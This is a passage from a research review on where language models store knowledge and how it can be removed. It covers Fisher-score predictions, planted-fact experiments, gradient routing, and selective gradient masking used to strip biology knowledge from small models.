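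Being able to write facts into low-scoring weights also doesn't mean the scores can predict the damage. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which has language models write new facts into their own weights, tried to use an empirical Fisher diagonal to limit the harm from these changes, but its predictions were too inaccurate to guarantee a limit. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights, but this couldn't explain the error, because the test used random changes, for which those interactions cancel on average. Possible causes include using the empirical Fisher instead of the true one, the small sample of about 49,000 tokens, and changes too large for the quadratic formula.

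One could also compute Fisher scores on the LACUNA models and check whether the weights with the planted facts stand out. They probably wouldn't, for a reason that has little to do with ordinary models. On a single token, a weight's gradient is the output gradient of its row, $h_i$, times the input to its column, $a_j$. In a row of 4,096 weights, about 614 belong to the forget mask and 3,482 don't, but all of them share the same $h_i$. Each column also contains both kinds of weight, and they share the same $a_j$. The gradients are therefore almost no help in identifying which of the scattered weights held the facts. This may also be why MemFlex scored exactly at chance. Planting facts in whole value vectors would be a fairer test, because all the weights in a vector share the same input.

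Ordinary training updates a matrix using these same products of $h_i$ and $a_j$, so the changes follow rows and columns rather than falling at random. This gives a gradient-based score a better chance of finding them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models trained without restrictions. Planting experiments show where facts can be stored when training is limited to chosen weights, which may be very different from where unrestricted training would store them.

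### Assigning storage during pretraining

Some researchers assign knowledge a place in the model from the start instead of looking for where the model stores it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the masks that *LACUNA* later adapted. These masks let different training data change different parts of a network. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model so that, in most layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one coordinate of the residual stream. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became linked to that coordinate, although the researchers hadn't routed them there.

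Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge they wanted to be able to remove. Text labeled as containing that knowledge could change only the reserved weights. When the model trained on text labeled as safe, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabeled text could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

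They used this to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. To see how easily the knowledge would return, they retrained the model on biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

| How they removed biology | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
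| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Removal by selective gradient masking lasted as long as the effect of leaving biology and closely related subjects out of training entirely. The penalty was equivalent to about 5 percent of the training compute. The result supports the idea that knowledge is hard to recover once the weights that hold it are removed, although the masking shaped the model throughout pretraining, whereas RMU only modified a finished model.

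Shilov and colleagues also trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the reserved weights assigned to Spanish. They turned off all masking and measured the size of the gradient in each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. This is the closest any of these planting experiments comes to checking a Fisher score. The reserved weights had much larger gradients on Spanish text than on English text, so a ratio of forget-set to retain-set Fisher scores would probably have picked them out as a group.

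The other weights had only slightly larger gradients on English than on Spanish. Yet the model lost most of its Spanish when the reserved weights were removed, so the others can't have held much of it on their own. Large gradients on Spanish text were therefore a poor sign that a weight stored Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, and squaring a gradient discards its direction.

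This was an easy case for a gradient score. The reserved weights formed whole neurons and attention heads, the training deliberately kept the two languages apart, and a language is a much broader target than a rare fact. The models were also very small. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for several kinds of dangerous knowledge. They found evidence that switching off a module can make the model behave much like one trained without that kind of knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, cautions that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.
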